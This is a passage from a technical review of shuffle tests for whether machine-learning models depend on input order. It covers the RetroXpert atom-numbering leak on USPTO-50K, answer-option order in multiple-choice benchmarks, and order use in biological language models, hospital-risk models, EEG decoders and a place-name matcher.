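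Purity also leaves out the prediction for the intact order. If a model predicts survival from the original record and death after every shuffle, its purity is a perfect 1. A model that gives every patient the same answer also scores 1, which may partly explain why purity was highest on the readmission task, where the model was only slightly better than chance. Many visits also had little to shuffle, because patients averaged only about two recorded diagnoses per visit.

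The 2,500 predictions for each task came from 50 patients. Even if the predictions had been stable for all 50, they could still be unstable for up to about 6% of patients in general, at 95% confidence. A better report would compare the prediction for each shuffled input with the prediction for the original input, include more patients and show how the change rates are distributed.

### Which orders to test, and how many

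Testing every order is feasible only for short inputs. Four answer options have 24 possible orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Goliakova and colleagues tested all the orders of the options in 17 multiple-choice tasks and checked how well the results from a few orders could have predicted the full results.

They used two strict measures. The *fluctuation rate* is the share of questions on which a model changes its answer at least once, and *worst accuracy* is the share that it answers correctly in every order tested. *Cyclic* orders move each option along by one place, with the last option going to the front, until every option has been in every position. The table shows how much of the variation in full fluctuation rates, across models and tasks, each measure predicted (R²):

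| Orders tested | Fluctuation rate | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original and reversed | 0.829 | 0.870 |
| Two random orders | 0.479 | 0.831 |
| Cyclic, one order per option | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| Random, one order per option | 0.941 | 0.914 |

Reversing the options worked much better than drawing two random orders. One reason may be that a reversal moves all four options, while more than a quarter of the other possible orders only swap two. Cyclic orders worked slightly better than the same number of random orders.

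These figures partly reflect weaker models' tendency to change their answers more. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over the same orders, predicted 87% to 88% of the variation, far more than the fluctuation rate from two random orders did.

A high R² also doesn't mean that a few orders give the right fluctuation rate. Suppose each new order has an independent 10% chance of changing a model's answer. The fluctuation rate is then 10% with the original and reversed orders, 27% with four cyclic orders and 91% with all 24. The change rate, averaged over the new orders, is 10% in all three cases, so it is a fairer way to compare studies that tested different numbers of orders.

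Cyclic and reversed orders suit short lists in which the model may favour a position. They work poorly for DNA sequences or heart-rate recordings because they keep almost all neighbours together. For example, moving the last hour of a night's heart-rate recording to the front leaves most of its rises and falls intact. Random shuffles break up these patterns, and the p-value formula assumes random shuffling.

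The number of shuffles depends on what the tester wants to learn. A few fresh permutations per case are usually enough to estimate the average fall on thousands of cases. Measuring stability for individual patients takes dozens per patient. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, but 999 are better because a result close to the threshold will vary less if someone repeats the test.

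In a retrained test, every shuffle requires training a new model, so running 999 shuffles is rarely practical. With only three shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.25, so it is better to report the three drops in performance and their spread.

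## Which models have been found to use an arbitrary order?

The best-documented case is RetroXpert, a model for retrosynthesis, the task of working back from a product molecule to the ingredients that made it. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *RetroXpert*, reported that its first suggestion matched the recorded ingredients for 65.5% of the test reactions in USPTO-50K, far more than any earlier model. They later found that information about the answers had leaked into the inputs, and they corrected the scores on the project's website. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *RetroComposer*, a paper with the same first author, list the corrected figures:

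| | RetroXpert, as published | RetroXpert, corrected | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction type unknown | 65.5% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Reaction type given | 70.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

The correction turned a lead of 12.9 points into a deficit of 2.2. The withdrawn score of 65.5% would still look excellent today. RSGPT, a language model pretrained on ten billion synthetic reactions, scores 63.4% on the same benchmark without pooling several predictions for each molecule.

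### How the answer got into the atom numbers

Each reaction in USPTO-50K has an *atom mapping*, which gives every atom of the product the same number as the corresponding atom in the ingredients. The numbers are supposed to be arbitrary. The documentation of Daylight, the company behind the SMILES notation for molecules, describes them as "numbers, without intrinsic meaning" that software may change freely.

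The atom numbers in USPTO-50K had a meaning, because atom 1 was part of the change in about 75% of reactions. According to Somnath and colleagues, only 6.3% of product atoms change connectivity, so if the numbers had been random, atom 1 would have been part of the change in about 6% of reactions.

It is unclear why the atom numbered 1 was so often a reacting atom. *RXNMapper-v2* reports that a program called NameRXN both mapped the atoms and classified the reactions. Such a program may recognise a type of reaction by its reacting atoms and number those first, but this is a guess.

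GraphRetro, the model that Somnath and colleagues trained after removing the leak, is much more accurate when it is given the location of the reaction. It normally predicts which bond or atom changes, then completes the resulting fragments into ingredients. Its overall accuracy was 53.7% with the reaction type unknown and 63.9% with the type given. When it was given the correct change and only had to complete the fragments, its accuracy was 75.6% and 77.4%, a gain of about 22 points in the first case and 13.5 in the second.

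After the correction, RetroXpert's scores fell by 15.1 points when the reaction type was not given and by 8.3 points when it was. This is consistent with a leak about the reaction's location, which helps less when the type is given because the type already narrows down where the reaction can be.

The atom numbering could have affected RetroXpert through at least two of its parts. Its first step was a graph network. Graph networks normally ignore how atoms are numbered, but this one represented each bond by concatenating the vectors of its two atoms, so the result depended on which atom came first. GraphRetro avoids this by using the sum and the absolute difference of the two vectors, which are the same in either order. RetroXpert's second step was a transformer that read the molecules as text, so it could use the order of the atoms directly.

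### How the leak survived standardisation

Yan and colleagues state in the original paper that all reactions were in canonical SMILES, which should have removed any trace of the numbering.

A SMILES string represents a molecule as text by listing its atoms along a path through the molecule, so one molecule has many valid strings. Ethyl acetate, for example, can be written as CCOC(C)=O or as C(C)(=O)OCC. *Canonicalisation* picks one of these strings by a fixed rule, so that the same molecule always gets the same string.

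*Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* attributes the problem to RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, whose canonicalisation gives different results depending on whether the atoms carry mapping numbers. If someone canonicalises a molecule before deleting the numbers, the order still depends on them.

Ethyl acetate shows how this can happen. A chemist can make it by joining a carbon of acetyl chloride to the oxygen of ethanol, and a retrosynthesis model has to break that bond. Suppose the reacting carbon is numbered 1, so the toolkit starts the string there. Deleting the numbers leaves C(C)(=O)OCC, whose first letter still marks the reacting carbon. Canonicalising again without the numbers gives CCOC(C)=O, which starts at the far end of the ethyl group.

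The remedy is to delete the numbers before canonicalising. A statement that the inputs were "canonicalised" is therefore not enough to rule out the leak, since the RetroXpert paper made the same statement. *SemiRetro* (2022) and *G2Retro as a two-step graph generative models for retrosynthesis prediction* both mention the leak and say that they canonicalised the molecules to avoid it. *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (2026) also gives the order of the steps, stating that it removed the original mapping from the test set and then standardised the products.

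It is harder to say how many other published results the leak inflated. Syntheseus mentions "some results" without listing them. When Somnath and colleagues compared GraphRetro with nine other models, they used RetroXpert's corrected scores but copied most of the other scores from earlier papers, so a leak affecting one of those scores would have gone unnoticed.

### Renumbering the atoms

Models such as GraphRetro need a mapping for training, because comparing the mapped product with its ingredients shows which bonds changed. Somnath and colleagues therefore replaced the numbers instead of just deleting them:

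1. They cleared the numbers from the product and converted it to canonical SMILES.
2. They numbered the product's atoms by their position in the new string.
3. They matched the old and new versions of the product to find out which old number corresponded to which new one.
4. They changed the numbers in the ingredients accordingly.
5. As a check, they compared how many changes they could extract from the reactions before and after.

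In ethyl acetate, this has the following effect:

| Atom | Old number | New number |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting carbon | 1 | 4 |
| Methyl carbon next to it | 2 | 5 |
| Double-bonded oxygen | 3 | 6 |
| Reacting oxygen | 4 | 3 |
| First carbon of the ethyl group | 5 | 2 |
| Last carbon of the ethyl group | 6 | 1 |

After the shuffle, the bond to break joins the atoms numbered 4 and 3 instead of 1 and 4. A model that always picks atom 1 would now pick the end of the ethyl group, which takes no part in the reaction.

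The new numbers can't leak the answer because they depend only on the product. Write P for the product, R for the ingredients and N for the numbering. If N is calculated from P alone, then

p(R | P, N) = p(R | P)

so a model that knows the product learns nothing more about the ingredients from the numbering. The original numbering was calculated from P and R together, and the equation did not hold for it.

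Canonical numbering removes the leak, but a model can still depend on the order. For example, it may learn that reacting atoms are rare at the start of a canonical string. That rule would hold for new molecules as long as the same software wrote the strings. Shuffling the atoms would lower this model's score, which would suggest that the model might do worse on strings from other software, but not that its benchmark score was inflated.

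### Random orders, invariant designs and pooled predictions

Another way to reduce or remove the dependence on order is to give the atoms a random order. *Representation-Guided Discrete Molecular Graph Retrosynthesis* (2026) describes how the model RetroBridge sorts the atoms by their mapping numbers and then applies a random permutation. Without the permutation, the sorting would have put atom 1 first and brought the leak back.

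RetroXpert used a limited version of this repair for a different order. Its transformer received the fragments of the product one after another, and Yan and colleagues wanted it to give the same ingredients whichever fragment came first. They added about 28,000 examples, with the fragments and ingredients in reverse order, to the original 40,000 training examples. They describe this as approximating permutation invariance and report that it worked well, but it did not address the order of the atoms.

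A model whose architecture is invariant to input order cannot depend on that order. *Permutation invariant graph-to-sequence model for template-free retrosynthesis and reaction prediction* (2021) introduced Graph2SMILES, which takes the product as a graph and outputs the ingredients as text. It reached 52.9% on USPTO-50K without being given the reaction type or using atom mapping. This is 2.5 points above RetroXpert's corrected score, so the model was competitive without using the order of the input atoms.

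Running a trained model on several orders of the same input and pooling the predictions can also reduce the effect of input order, without changing the model. Tu, Stuyver and Coley (2022), in *Predictive chemistry*, list using several SMILES strings for one molecule among the common ways to improve performance. One simple pooling method gives a prediction 1/k points each time it is ranked k-th, and adds up the points. If one set of ingredients is ranked first, second and first for three strings, it gets 2.5 points and beats a set ranked second, first and third, which gets about 1.8.

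RSGPT's accuracy rises from 63.4% to 77.0% when it pools its answers for 20 augmented versions of each input. If those versions differ only in the order of the atoms, the model must often give different answers for different orders, because pooling identical answers would not change the accuracy.

### Putting the reacting atoms first on purpose

*Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deliberately recreates the pattern that made USPTO-50K misleading. Its method lists a reacting atom first, orders the others by their distance from it, and adds empty places at the end for atoms that the ingredients have and the product lacks. A transformer with position codes can then learn that the reaction happens at the start of the list.

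During training, the ingredients are known, so Wang and colleagues can use the mapping to find the atoms that react. They then delete the mapping numbers and create one training example for each reacting atom, with that atom first in the list. For a new product, a separate graph network predicts the reacting atoms from the product alone. The atom order of a test molecule is therefore again calculated from P, and the equation above holds. A chemist could produce the same order for a molecule that nobody has made yet, which was impossible with the original numbers in USPTO-50K.

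The paper also reports what happens when the test molecules are arranged by their true reacting atoms:

| Source of the order in the test molecules | Accuracy on USPTO-50K |
|---|---|
| Predicted reacting atoms | 61.2% |
| True reacting atoms | 71.1% |

The second row contains a deliberate leak. Wang and colleagues state that they include it only to find their method's upper limit, and that readers should compare the first row with other models.

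The evidence is weaker for their claim that a good order can replace a larger model. On USPTO-Full, a dataset of about a million reactions, a model with 280,000 parameters matched one with 65 million parameters that used canonical order, but the small model was given the true reacting atoms. With predicted reacting atoms, the largest model scored 51.2%, only 0.8 points more than with canonical order.

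Wang and colleagues also tested how strongly the model depends on the order by removing the position codes, so that the transformer could no longer tell where an atom stood in the list. Accuracy on USPTO-50K was 50.4%, compared with 71.0% for the full model. Some of this difference may have another cause, since a model without position codes also has trouble telling the empty places from real atoms.

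The other experiment replaced the correct starting atom with a random one in a growing share of test molecules, without retraining the model. Accuracy fell steadily. When fewer than about 35% to 40% of the starting atoms were correct, the model did worse than one trained on canonical order.

This second experiment is close to a frozen test, and the designers intended the fall in accuracy. The order was originally arbitrary, but they used it to pass information from one network to another. A useful test of this model would measure how often that information is correct for new kinds of molecules, because a wrong starting atom misleads the model.

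### Sorted atoms and sorted chromosomes

Many datasets list the parts of each input in an order chosen for convenience, which depends only on the input's content. QM9, a widely used collection of small molecules with calculated properties, lists each molecule's hydrogen atoms after the heavier ones. Anyone who knows the atoms can reproduce this order, so it can't leak the molecule's properties. But a network with separate weights for each place in the list can learn to rely on carbon, nitrogen or oxygen being in the first places and hydrogen in the last. If another program lists the same atoms differently, the network receives an input unlike any it was trained on, and its predictions may be far off.

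In population genetics, the rows of a haplotype matrix are chromosomes in no particular order, and some researchers sort them so that similar chromosomes lie next to each other. Sorting can raise the accuracy of a convolutional network, whose small filters only compare neighbouring entries, because it puts nearly identical chromosomes in a block that a filter can detect.

The sorting rule can also affect what the network learns. Positive selection leaves many chromosomes alike, so sorting by similarity turns this sign of selection into a large, simple shape. The network is then less likely to learn from other signs, such as variant frequencies. If a researcher later finds that the network relies on shared haplotypes, part of that reliance may come from the sorting.

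For such models, shuffling before the sorting tests something different from shuffling after it. Shuffling the raw rows and then preprocessing them as usual tests the whole procedure as people will use it. The predictions should not change, except where the sorting rule leaves ties. Shuffling the rows after the sorting shows how much the network depends on the sorted order. A large drop in performance is not a fault in that case, provided that every future input is sorted the same way.

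An architecture that is invariant to row order needs no sorting rule. It can process each chromosome separately and average the results, although a simple average makes it harder to compare chromosomes with each other. Training on random row orders is a compromise, because the network can still compare neighbouring rows but cannot rely on any particular order.

### Answer options

Language models read all input as a sequence, including lists whose order means nothing. The simplest example is the list of answer options in a multiple-choice question. Because these lists are short, an obvious fix is to average the model's predictions over different orders of the options.

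Suppose that a model's score for option i in position j is the sum of a part that depends on the content and a part that depends on the position:

score = cᵢ + bⱼ

Across the four cyclic orders of four options, each option appears once in each position. The average score of option i is then its content term cᵢ plus the mean of the four position terms. That mean is the same for every option, so the option with the largest cᵢ has the highest average score.

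For example, the correct option might have a content score of 2.0 and the others 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5, and the model might add 1 to whichever option comes first. If the option with 1.5 comes first, it gets 2.5 and the model answers wrongly. Averaged over the four cyclic orders, the correct option gets 2.25 and the next-highest option gets 1.75.

This takes four runs for each question and is exact only if the two parts add together. A model may also react to which options are next to each other, which cyclic orders barely change. The repair improves the answers without changing the model, so the old behaviour returns when someone uses the model with a single order.

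Some options can't move freely. "None of the above" has to come last, "both A and B" has to change its letters when the options move, and numerical options are usually listed in ascending order. A tester should leave such questions out or shuffle only the options that can move. Otherwise, some answers will change because the question no longer makes sense.

Testers can also use the order of the options to look for memorisation. A model that saw a benchmark during training may have learned that the answer to a certain question is C. It should then do better with the published order than with others. But such a gain can also have an innocent cause. Suppose that a model knows the answers to half of the questions in a medical exam and answers C to the rest, and that C is correct for 40% of the questions in either half. Its score with the published order is

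0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%

After a random reordering, C is correct for only 25% of the questions the model doesn't know, so the score is 62.5%. The extra 7.5 points in the original order come from the model's preference for C and an uneven answer key, not from memorisation.

A better comparison keeps the correct option in its place and rearranges only the wrong ones. A model's preference for the letter C then helps equally in both versions. If the published order still gives a higher score, memorisation becomes more plausible, although a natural sequence among the options could also explain it. The test can also miss memorisation, because a model that has memorised the text of the correct option, and not its letter, will find it in any order.

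### Table columns written as text

Developers often give a table to a language model by writing each row as a sentence or a list, such as "age: 71, sex: female, heart rate: 96". The order of the columns then determines the order of the words. Because each value appears with its column name, a tester can shuffle the columns separately for each row and every value will still be identifiable.

Shuffling the columns should not change the predictions, but a causal language model is unlikely to pass this test perfectly, because its internal representation of each value depends on which columns came before it.

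Writing the columns in one fixed order keeps the predictions consistent as long as the table stays the same. The predictions can still change if another hospital exports its columns differently or adds a new one in the middle. Developers who expect such changes can train the model on a new column order for every row or average its predictions over several orders.

A model can be trained on sequences without depending on their order. Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models received every experiment as text, but shuffling the trials in the odd-one-out task hardly affected them.

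## Do models use order where it should matter?

The letters of DNA and the amino acids of a protein have a meaningful order, so a model that needs the sequence should do worse after shuffling. Fang and colleagues ran frozen tests on six models that combine a language model with biological data. In most of these models, a separate foundation model turns a DNA sequence, a protein or a cell's gene activity into vectors. The language model receives the vectors with a question and often written facts, such as a gene's name. Fang and colleagues shuffled the biological data and recomputed the vectors, but left the question and written facts unchanged.

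| Model and task | What they shuffled | Intact | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason, disease linked to a DNA variant | DNA letters | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| BioReason-Pro, protein function | Amino acids | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| ChatNT, splice donors | DNA letters | 0.988 | 0.502 |
| ChatNT, splice acceptors | DNA letters | 0.987 | 0.502 |
| ChatNT, TATA promoters | DNA letters | 0.971 | 0.577 |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale, cell type | Order of the genes | 0.446 | 0.351 |
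| CellWhisperer, immune cell type | Activity values among the genes | 0.98 | 0.53 |

(BioReason-Pro's score combines precision and recall. CellWhisperer's is the share of cells of other types that fit the correct answer less well than the cell itself does. The other scores are accuracies.)

The sixth model, Prot2Text-V2, writes descriptions of what proteins do. When it received no protein name or species, shuffling the amino acids lowered the similarity between its descriptions and the reference texts by 0.177.

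ChatNT has only the DNA to use in answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sequence contains a splice donor, which marks one end of a stretch that the cell cuts out of its RNA. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so its accuracy of 0.502 on shuffled sequences is no better than chance. But the labels describe the intact sequences, and a shuffled sequence has probably lost its splice site. A model that reasonably answered "no" to every shuffled sequence would also score 0.5. The result shows that ChatNT uses the order, but not that its answers about the shuffled sequences were wrong.

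BioReason's unchanged score is more worrying. The model receives a stretch of normal DNA and the same stretch with a variant, and has to name the disease the variant contributes to. *BioReason* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that accuracy on disease prediction rose from 86% to 98%. BioReason's developers did not release the trained model, so Fang and colleagues tested versions that several of them had trained for an earlier project.

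Shuffling the DNA letters changed 101 of BioReason's 1,449 answers: 35 went from right to wrong, 36 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong disease to another. Running the intact inputs a second time changed no answers, so the shuffle must have caused all 101 changes. BioReason therefore responds to the order of the letters, but this doesn't make its answers more accurate. At an earlier training stage, shuffling changed 229 answers and lowered accuracy from 0.823 to 0.814. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on intact DNA and made the answers less sensitive to the DNA.

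BioReason-Pro showed the same pattern on 14,102 human proteins. Shuffling changed the predicted set of functions for 46.8% of them, but the predictions got better for 11.2% and worse for 10.8%. The score may have stayed stable partly because the written facts include predictions from another program, GO-GPT, which still received the intact sequence. Information about amino acid order could therefore reach BioReason-Pro indirectly.

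### Gene lists and the number of visible genes

Cell2Sentence-Scale reads a list of a cell's 1,000 most active genes, from most to least active. Shuffling the list hides how active each gene is relative to the others, but not which genes are on it. Shuffling lowered the model's score from 0.446 to 0.351, so the model does use the order. But guessing would score only about 0.06, so most of the model's success depended on which genes were listed.

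Fang and colleagues also replaced the 1,000 genes with a random selection from all the cell's active genes, still listed in order of activity. Accuracy fell to 0.406, so losing the order lowered it more than losing some of the genes did. But in the three collections of immune cells, the new lists still contained more than half of the original genes.

When a model can read only part of a list, the tester has to cut the list to length before shuffling it. Palayew, Wang and Bader (2025), in *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared shuffling before and after the cut on cells from the aorta, using a text encoder that could read only about 152 genes per cell. When they shuffled just those genes, the accuracy of cell-type predictions fell from 0.906 to 0.856. When they shuffled the full list first, the encoder received a random selection of the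 cell's active genes, and accuracy fell to 0.334. Most of that larger fall came from the change in which genes the encoder read.

The encoder also lost more without the order than its accuracy showed. When Palayew and colleagues shuffled only the visible genes, the F1 score, averaged so that rare cell types count as much as common ones, fell from 0.841 to 0.681. The order therefore seems to matter more for some of the rarer types.

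CellWhisperer's large fall shows only that the model uses the cell data, not whether it relies on their order. Fang and colleagues changed the information about the cell by moving the activity values from one gene to another, which can turn an inactive gene into the most active one.

### Is the input uninformative, or does the model ignore it?

BioReason's unchanged score has at least three possible explanations. The DNA may contain no information about the disease, the written facts may already contain everything the DNA could add, or the model may fail to use information it receives. Fang and colleagues ran two further tests to tell these apart.

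Each *evidence conflict* for BioReason combined the DNA from one question with the gene and pathway text from another question that had a different answer. BioReason named the disease that matched the text in 97.9% of 1,216 conflicts. Both parts of each prompt were natural, so this test avoids the unnatural sequences that shuffling creates, although the combination was artificial. BioReason-Pro followed GO-GPT's predictions over the protein sequence in 99.7% of conflicts.

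Three other models usually followed the biological data when it conflicted with the text. Prot2Text-V2 followed the protein sequence over a conflicting name in 97.0% of cases, Cell2Sentence-Scale followed the gene list over a conflicting description in 93.7%, and CellWhisperer followed the cell data over a conflicting gene list in 96.1%. ChatNT receives no text that could conflict with its DNA input.

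Relying more on the text can be reasonable if the text is the better evidence. Fang and colleagues therefore trained *linear probes* to predict the answer directly from the vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain relevant information, whether or not the language model uses it.

For 1,284 of BioReason's 1,449 questions, the text alone determines the answer, so even a model that could use the DNA perfectly might not need to. The probing focused on the other 165 questions, in which the same text appears with different DNA and different diseases. Always choosing the most common disease for a given text was right 70.8% of the time, and the probe was right 73.6% of the time, a difference of only about five questions. A probe that received both the DNA vectors and the text did slightly worse than one that received the DNA vectors alone.

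This is weak evidence that the DNA adds much to the text. It also doesn't show that the information lies in the order of the letters, because the probes saw only intact DNA. Training another probe on shuffled DNA, as Civale and colleagues did for DNA foundation models, would show how much of the accuracy could come from composition alone. But BioReason clearly didn't make full use of its inputs. Across versions that differed in size and training settings, its accuracy on these 165 questions was only about 0.42 to 0.58, well below what the text alone allows.

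The case against BioReason-Pro is stronger. Fang and colleagues chose 540 proteins whose families contain members with and without a certain property, so that knowing the family was not enough. They then compared the model with probes on the vectors it receives:

| Property | Probe, AUC | BioReason-Pro, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Transport to an organelle | 0.921 | 0.890 |
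| DNA binding | 0.898 | 0.736 |

For DNA binding, the vectors contained a lot of information that the model did not turn into correct predictions. For enzyme activity, the probe did no better than the model, so it gave no sign of unused information.

### Training a model to read the sequence

BioReason writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning usually begins by naming the letter that the variant changed. On 145 test questions, the version trained with reinforcement learning always named a change from T to C, whether the DNA was intact or shuffled. This step therefore did not depend on the sequence, even though the written reasoning looked like an analysis of it.

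Fang and colleagues then trained new versions of the model to identify the changed letter. With stretches of 257 letters around the variant, the model identified the right change in 67.1% of cases, but in only 12.2% after shuffling. Shuffling lowered its accuracy on the earlier disease task by just 2.1 points, which suggests that the model now relied on order for the new task but still hardly used it for diseases.

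On the new task, the model had mostly learned to recognise familiar sequences. Most of the DNA in the test questions had also appeared in the training questions, with different text. For DNA it had never seen, the model named the right change only 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for always naming the most common change. Shuffling makes a familiar sequence unrecognisable, so a large fall in the score can come from memorisation as well as from an ability to read DNA.

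### Using order without benefiting from it

If a model performs worse after shuffling, it uses the order, but a model without access to the order might still do better. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* made both comparisons. It used UK general practice records to predict which patients aged 65 or over would have an emergency hospital admission in the following year. Its neural network, TG-CNN, receives each patient's diagnoses and prescriptions as a sequence with the time between events, and gives less weight to older events.

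The study shuffled the events in the records of 63,347 test patients 50 times, without retraining the network. Precision, accuracy, F1, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve all fell. Log loss, the Brier score and the expected calibration error, which measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, also got worse. Only recall improved, so the network missed fewer of the patients who went on to be admitted.

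According to the study, shuffling improves recall because the network gives too little weight to old diagnoses. Doctors in the UK often record a long-term condition in full when they first diagnose it, but not at every later visit. So a serious illness may appear only once, many years back in the record, and shuffling can move it to a position where the network gives it more weight.

A simpler explanation is that shuffling raised the predicted risks in general, so the network flagged more patients. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients are admitted to hospital:

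| | Patients flagged | Flagged and admitted | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Shuffled | 40 | 12 | 60% | 30% | 64% |

In this example, the network has become worse at picking out the right patients, but its recall still rises while its precision and accuracy fall, as in the study. Flagging the same number of patients before and after the shuffle would show whether recall still rises. The AUC does not depend on how many patients the network flags, so its fall is better evidence that the order helped the network rank patients by risk.

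Order did not help TG-CNN enough to beat simpler models. With the order intact, it had an AUC of 0.702 on the test patients, compared with 0.710 for a random forest and 0.733 for LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops weak predictors. Both simpler models used only demographic details, such as age and sex, and whether each condition or prescription had ever appeared in a patient's record.

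The ranking of the two simpler models is uncertain. In cross-validation on the training patients, the random forest scored highest, at 0.734, followed by TG-CNN at 0.712 and LASSO at 0.705. In both comparisons, though, the best model had no information about order.

The study argues that an older patient's risk over a year depends mainly on which illnesses and medicines have accumulated, and much less on their sequence. This is plausible, but TG-CNN may also use the sequence poorly. Its validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the training data, and its discounting of old events may have removed information that the simpler models kept. Retraining TG-CNN on shuffled records would help separate these explanations, because a clearly lower score would mean that the order does help and that something else limits TG-CNN's performance.

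Greater reliance on order did not bring greater accuracy in fetal heart monitoring either. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) compared models on recordings made before labour, with the time order intact and shuffled. Shuffling lowered the AUC of one model, CL-embedding, only from 0.833 to 0.816. It lowered the AUC of 1D SE-ResNet, a convolutional network, from 0.824 to 0.675. The convolutional network therefore relied on order far more, yet it was slightly less accurate on intact recordings. A classifier can evidently do quite well on this task with very little information about timing.

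### Decoding movement from EEG

Models need timing more when they have to reconstruct a movement. *NeuroMotion* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts people's movements from EEG recordings in three datasets, which cover walking on level ground, ramps and stairs; walking on a treadmill; and reaching and grasping. Its model first learns a small vocabulary of short movements from motion recordings alone. It then learns to predict from two seconds of EEG which of these movements took place.

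Liu and colleagues kept the vocabulary and retrained the rest of the model on shuffled EEG. They drew a fresh permutation for each two-second window and applied it to all electrodes alike, so simultaneous readings stayed together. They also trained versions on EEG played backwards and on zeros in place of EEG. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual movement, with R² in brackets:

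| Input | Full-body walking | Treadmill | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact EEG | 0.510 (0.197) | 0.517 (0.212) | 0.674 (0.235) |
| Reversed EEG | 0.408 (0.043) | 0.395 (0.054) | 0.645 (0.148) |
| Shuffled EEG | 0.083 (−0.461) | 0.004 (−0.626) | 0.511 (−0.162) |
| Zeros | 0.010 (−0.730) | 0.003 (−0.699) | 0.000 (−0.412) |

On the treadmill data, the model did only slightly better with shuffled EEG than with no EEG. Liu and colleagues retrained the model, so a mismatch between training and test inputs can't explain this. The model could find almost nothing useful in the readings without their order. The result for full-body walking was nearly as clear.

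For reaching, the correlation fell only to 0.511, but R² dropped below zero, which means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average. The two measures can disagree because correlation stays the same when every prediction is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is perfect but R² is −149.

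Liu and colleagues conclude that the pattern across the electrodes at a single moment carries information about reaching. The way they calculated the correlation may also have contributed to their result. They pooled the time points of all windows, so a model can do well by telling apart windows with different average wrist acceleration, even if it can't follow the movement within a window. Shuffling inside a window preserves properties of the whole window, such as the overall strength of the signal.

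Unlike shuffling, playing every window backwards is a fixed permutation that destroys no information, so the lower scores on reversed recordings show only that reversed EEG suits this architecture less well. Training matches each short stretch of EEG with the movement at the same position in the window, and reversal pairs movements with the wrong stretches.

The results are averages over only four people per dataset, and the model's performance varied considerably between them. This matters little for the collapse in performance on the treadmill data, but the small difference between intact and reversed EEG for reaching could easily change with other participants.

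### A place-name matcher that accepted anagrams

Gadd (2026), in *Symphonym*, describes a model that scored well on a standard benchmark even though it largely ignored order. The model matches different spellings of a place name across 36 writing systems, such as "London" and its Russian spelling. It turns each name into a vector and accepts two names as a possible match if their vectors are similar enough.

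To test whether the order of the letters mattered, Gadd compared 319 names with several kinds of alternatives and counted how many the model accepted:

| Alternative | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Another recorded name of the same place | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| All letters in random order | 70.5% | 5.0% |
| Letters reversed | 47.6% | 0.0% |
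| An unrelated name | 4.1% | 2.5% |

The original model accepted random anagrams of a name almost as often as real variants, and for about one name in four it ranked an anagram above the real variant. Some similarity is expected because an anagram contains the same letters as the original name, but an acceptance rate so close to the rate for real variants is alarming.

The model's architecture includes a recurrent network, so it could have used the order. Gadd blames the training data, which contained no examples where order determined whether two names matched. The only examples that did involve order trained the model to ignore it. They treated names with swapped letters, such as "Lodnon", as matches for "London" so that the model would tolerate typing errors.

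The repair was to add anagrams as examples of mismatches. The last stage of training uses sets of three names: an anchor a, a name p that should match it, and a name n that should not. If d is the distance between two vectors, the training minimises

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.3)

which is zero only once n is at least 0.3 further from the anchor than p is. If n is an anagram of a, the model can't achieve this by comparing letters alone, because the anagram has exactly the same letters as the anchor.

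To avoid contradicting the examples of typing errors, Gadd used an anagram as a mismatch only if at least half of its letters had changed position. This rules out "Lodnon", which differs from "London" in two of six positions, but allows "Ondlon", which differs in four. The new model accepts only 5.0% of random anagrams and still tolerates almost all typing errors.

The new model also had more and better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anagrams. But better data alone seems unlikely to have cut the acceptance of anagrams so sharply while leaving the other rates almost unchanged. The new model is also slightly worse at separating true from false matches overall, possibly because of the anagrams, with an AUC of 0.9270 compared with 0.9324.

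Ordinary testing had not revealed the problem. On a benchmark of medieval Hebrew and Arabic place names, the original model ranked a correct match first for 85.2% of names, compared with 81.5% for the best string-comparison method. Real lists of places probably contain few anagrams, so a model can usually find the right name from its sounds or letters without relying much on their order.

### When composition is enough

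The models that ignored a meaningful order all had an easier way to get the right answers during training. BioReason always received the name of the gene, and a table of the most common disease for each gene answers 93.2% of the test questions correctly. BioReason-Pro always received text that helped predict a protein's function. The place-name matcher could tell most names apart by their letters.

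Of the other four models in the study by Fang and colleagues, ChatNT, Cell2Sentence-Scale and CellWhisperer had no other input that reliably revealed the answer. The fourth, Prot2Text-V2, received protein names, but its training hid the name 80% of the time. Fang and colleagues point out that the six models also differ in architecture, task, data and size, so this pattern doesn't prove that the text caused the neglect. Retraining BioReason with the gene name often hidden would test this directly.

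The place-name matcher suggests a second remedy: adding training examples that a model can get right only by using the order. The failed attempt with BioReason shows that these examples need to be part of the task. Training BioReason to name a changed letter made it more sensitive to the sequence, but it could still predict the disease from the gene.

Sometimes a model ignores a meaningful order because the task doesn't require it. Lists of illnesses and medicines may be enough to predict hospital admissions, just as local fragments were enough for many of the peptide predictions. A tester can check this by training a good model without access to the order. If that model does as well as the best models that use the order, an unchanged score after shuffling probably doesn't indicate a fault in the original model.

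An average over a whole test set can still hide the cases that depend on order. Shuffling could hardly have lowered BioReason's score much, because the text determined the answer to 1,284 of its 1,449 questions. The most informative test cases have different answers but share the easier clue, such as two names with the same letters, or two patients with the same variant gene and different diseases.

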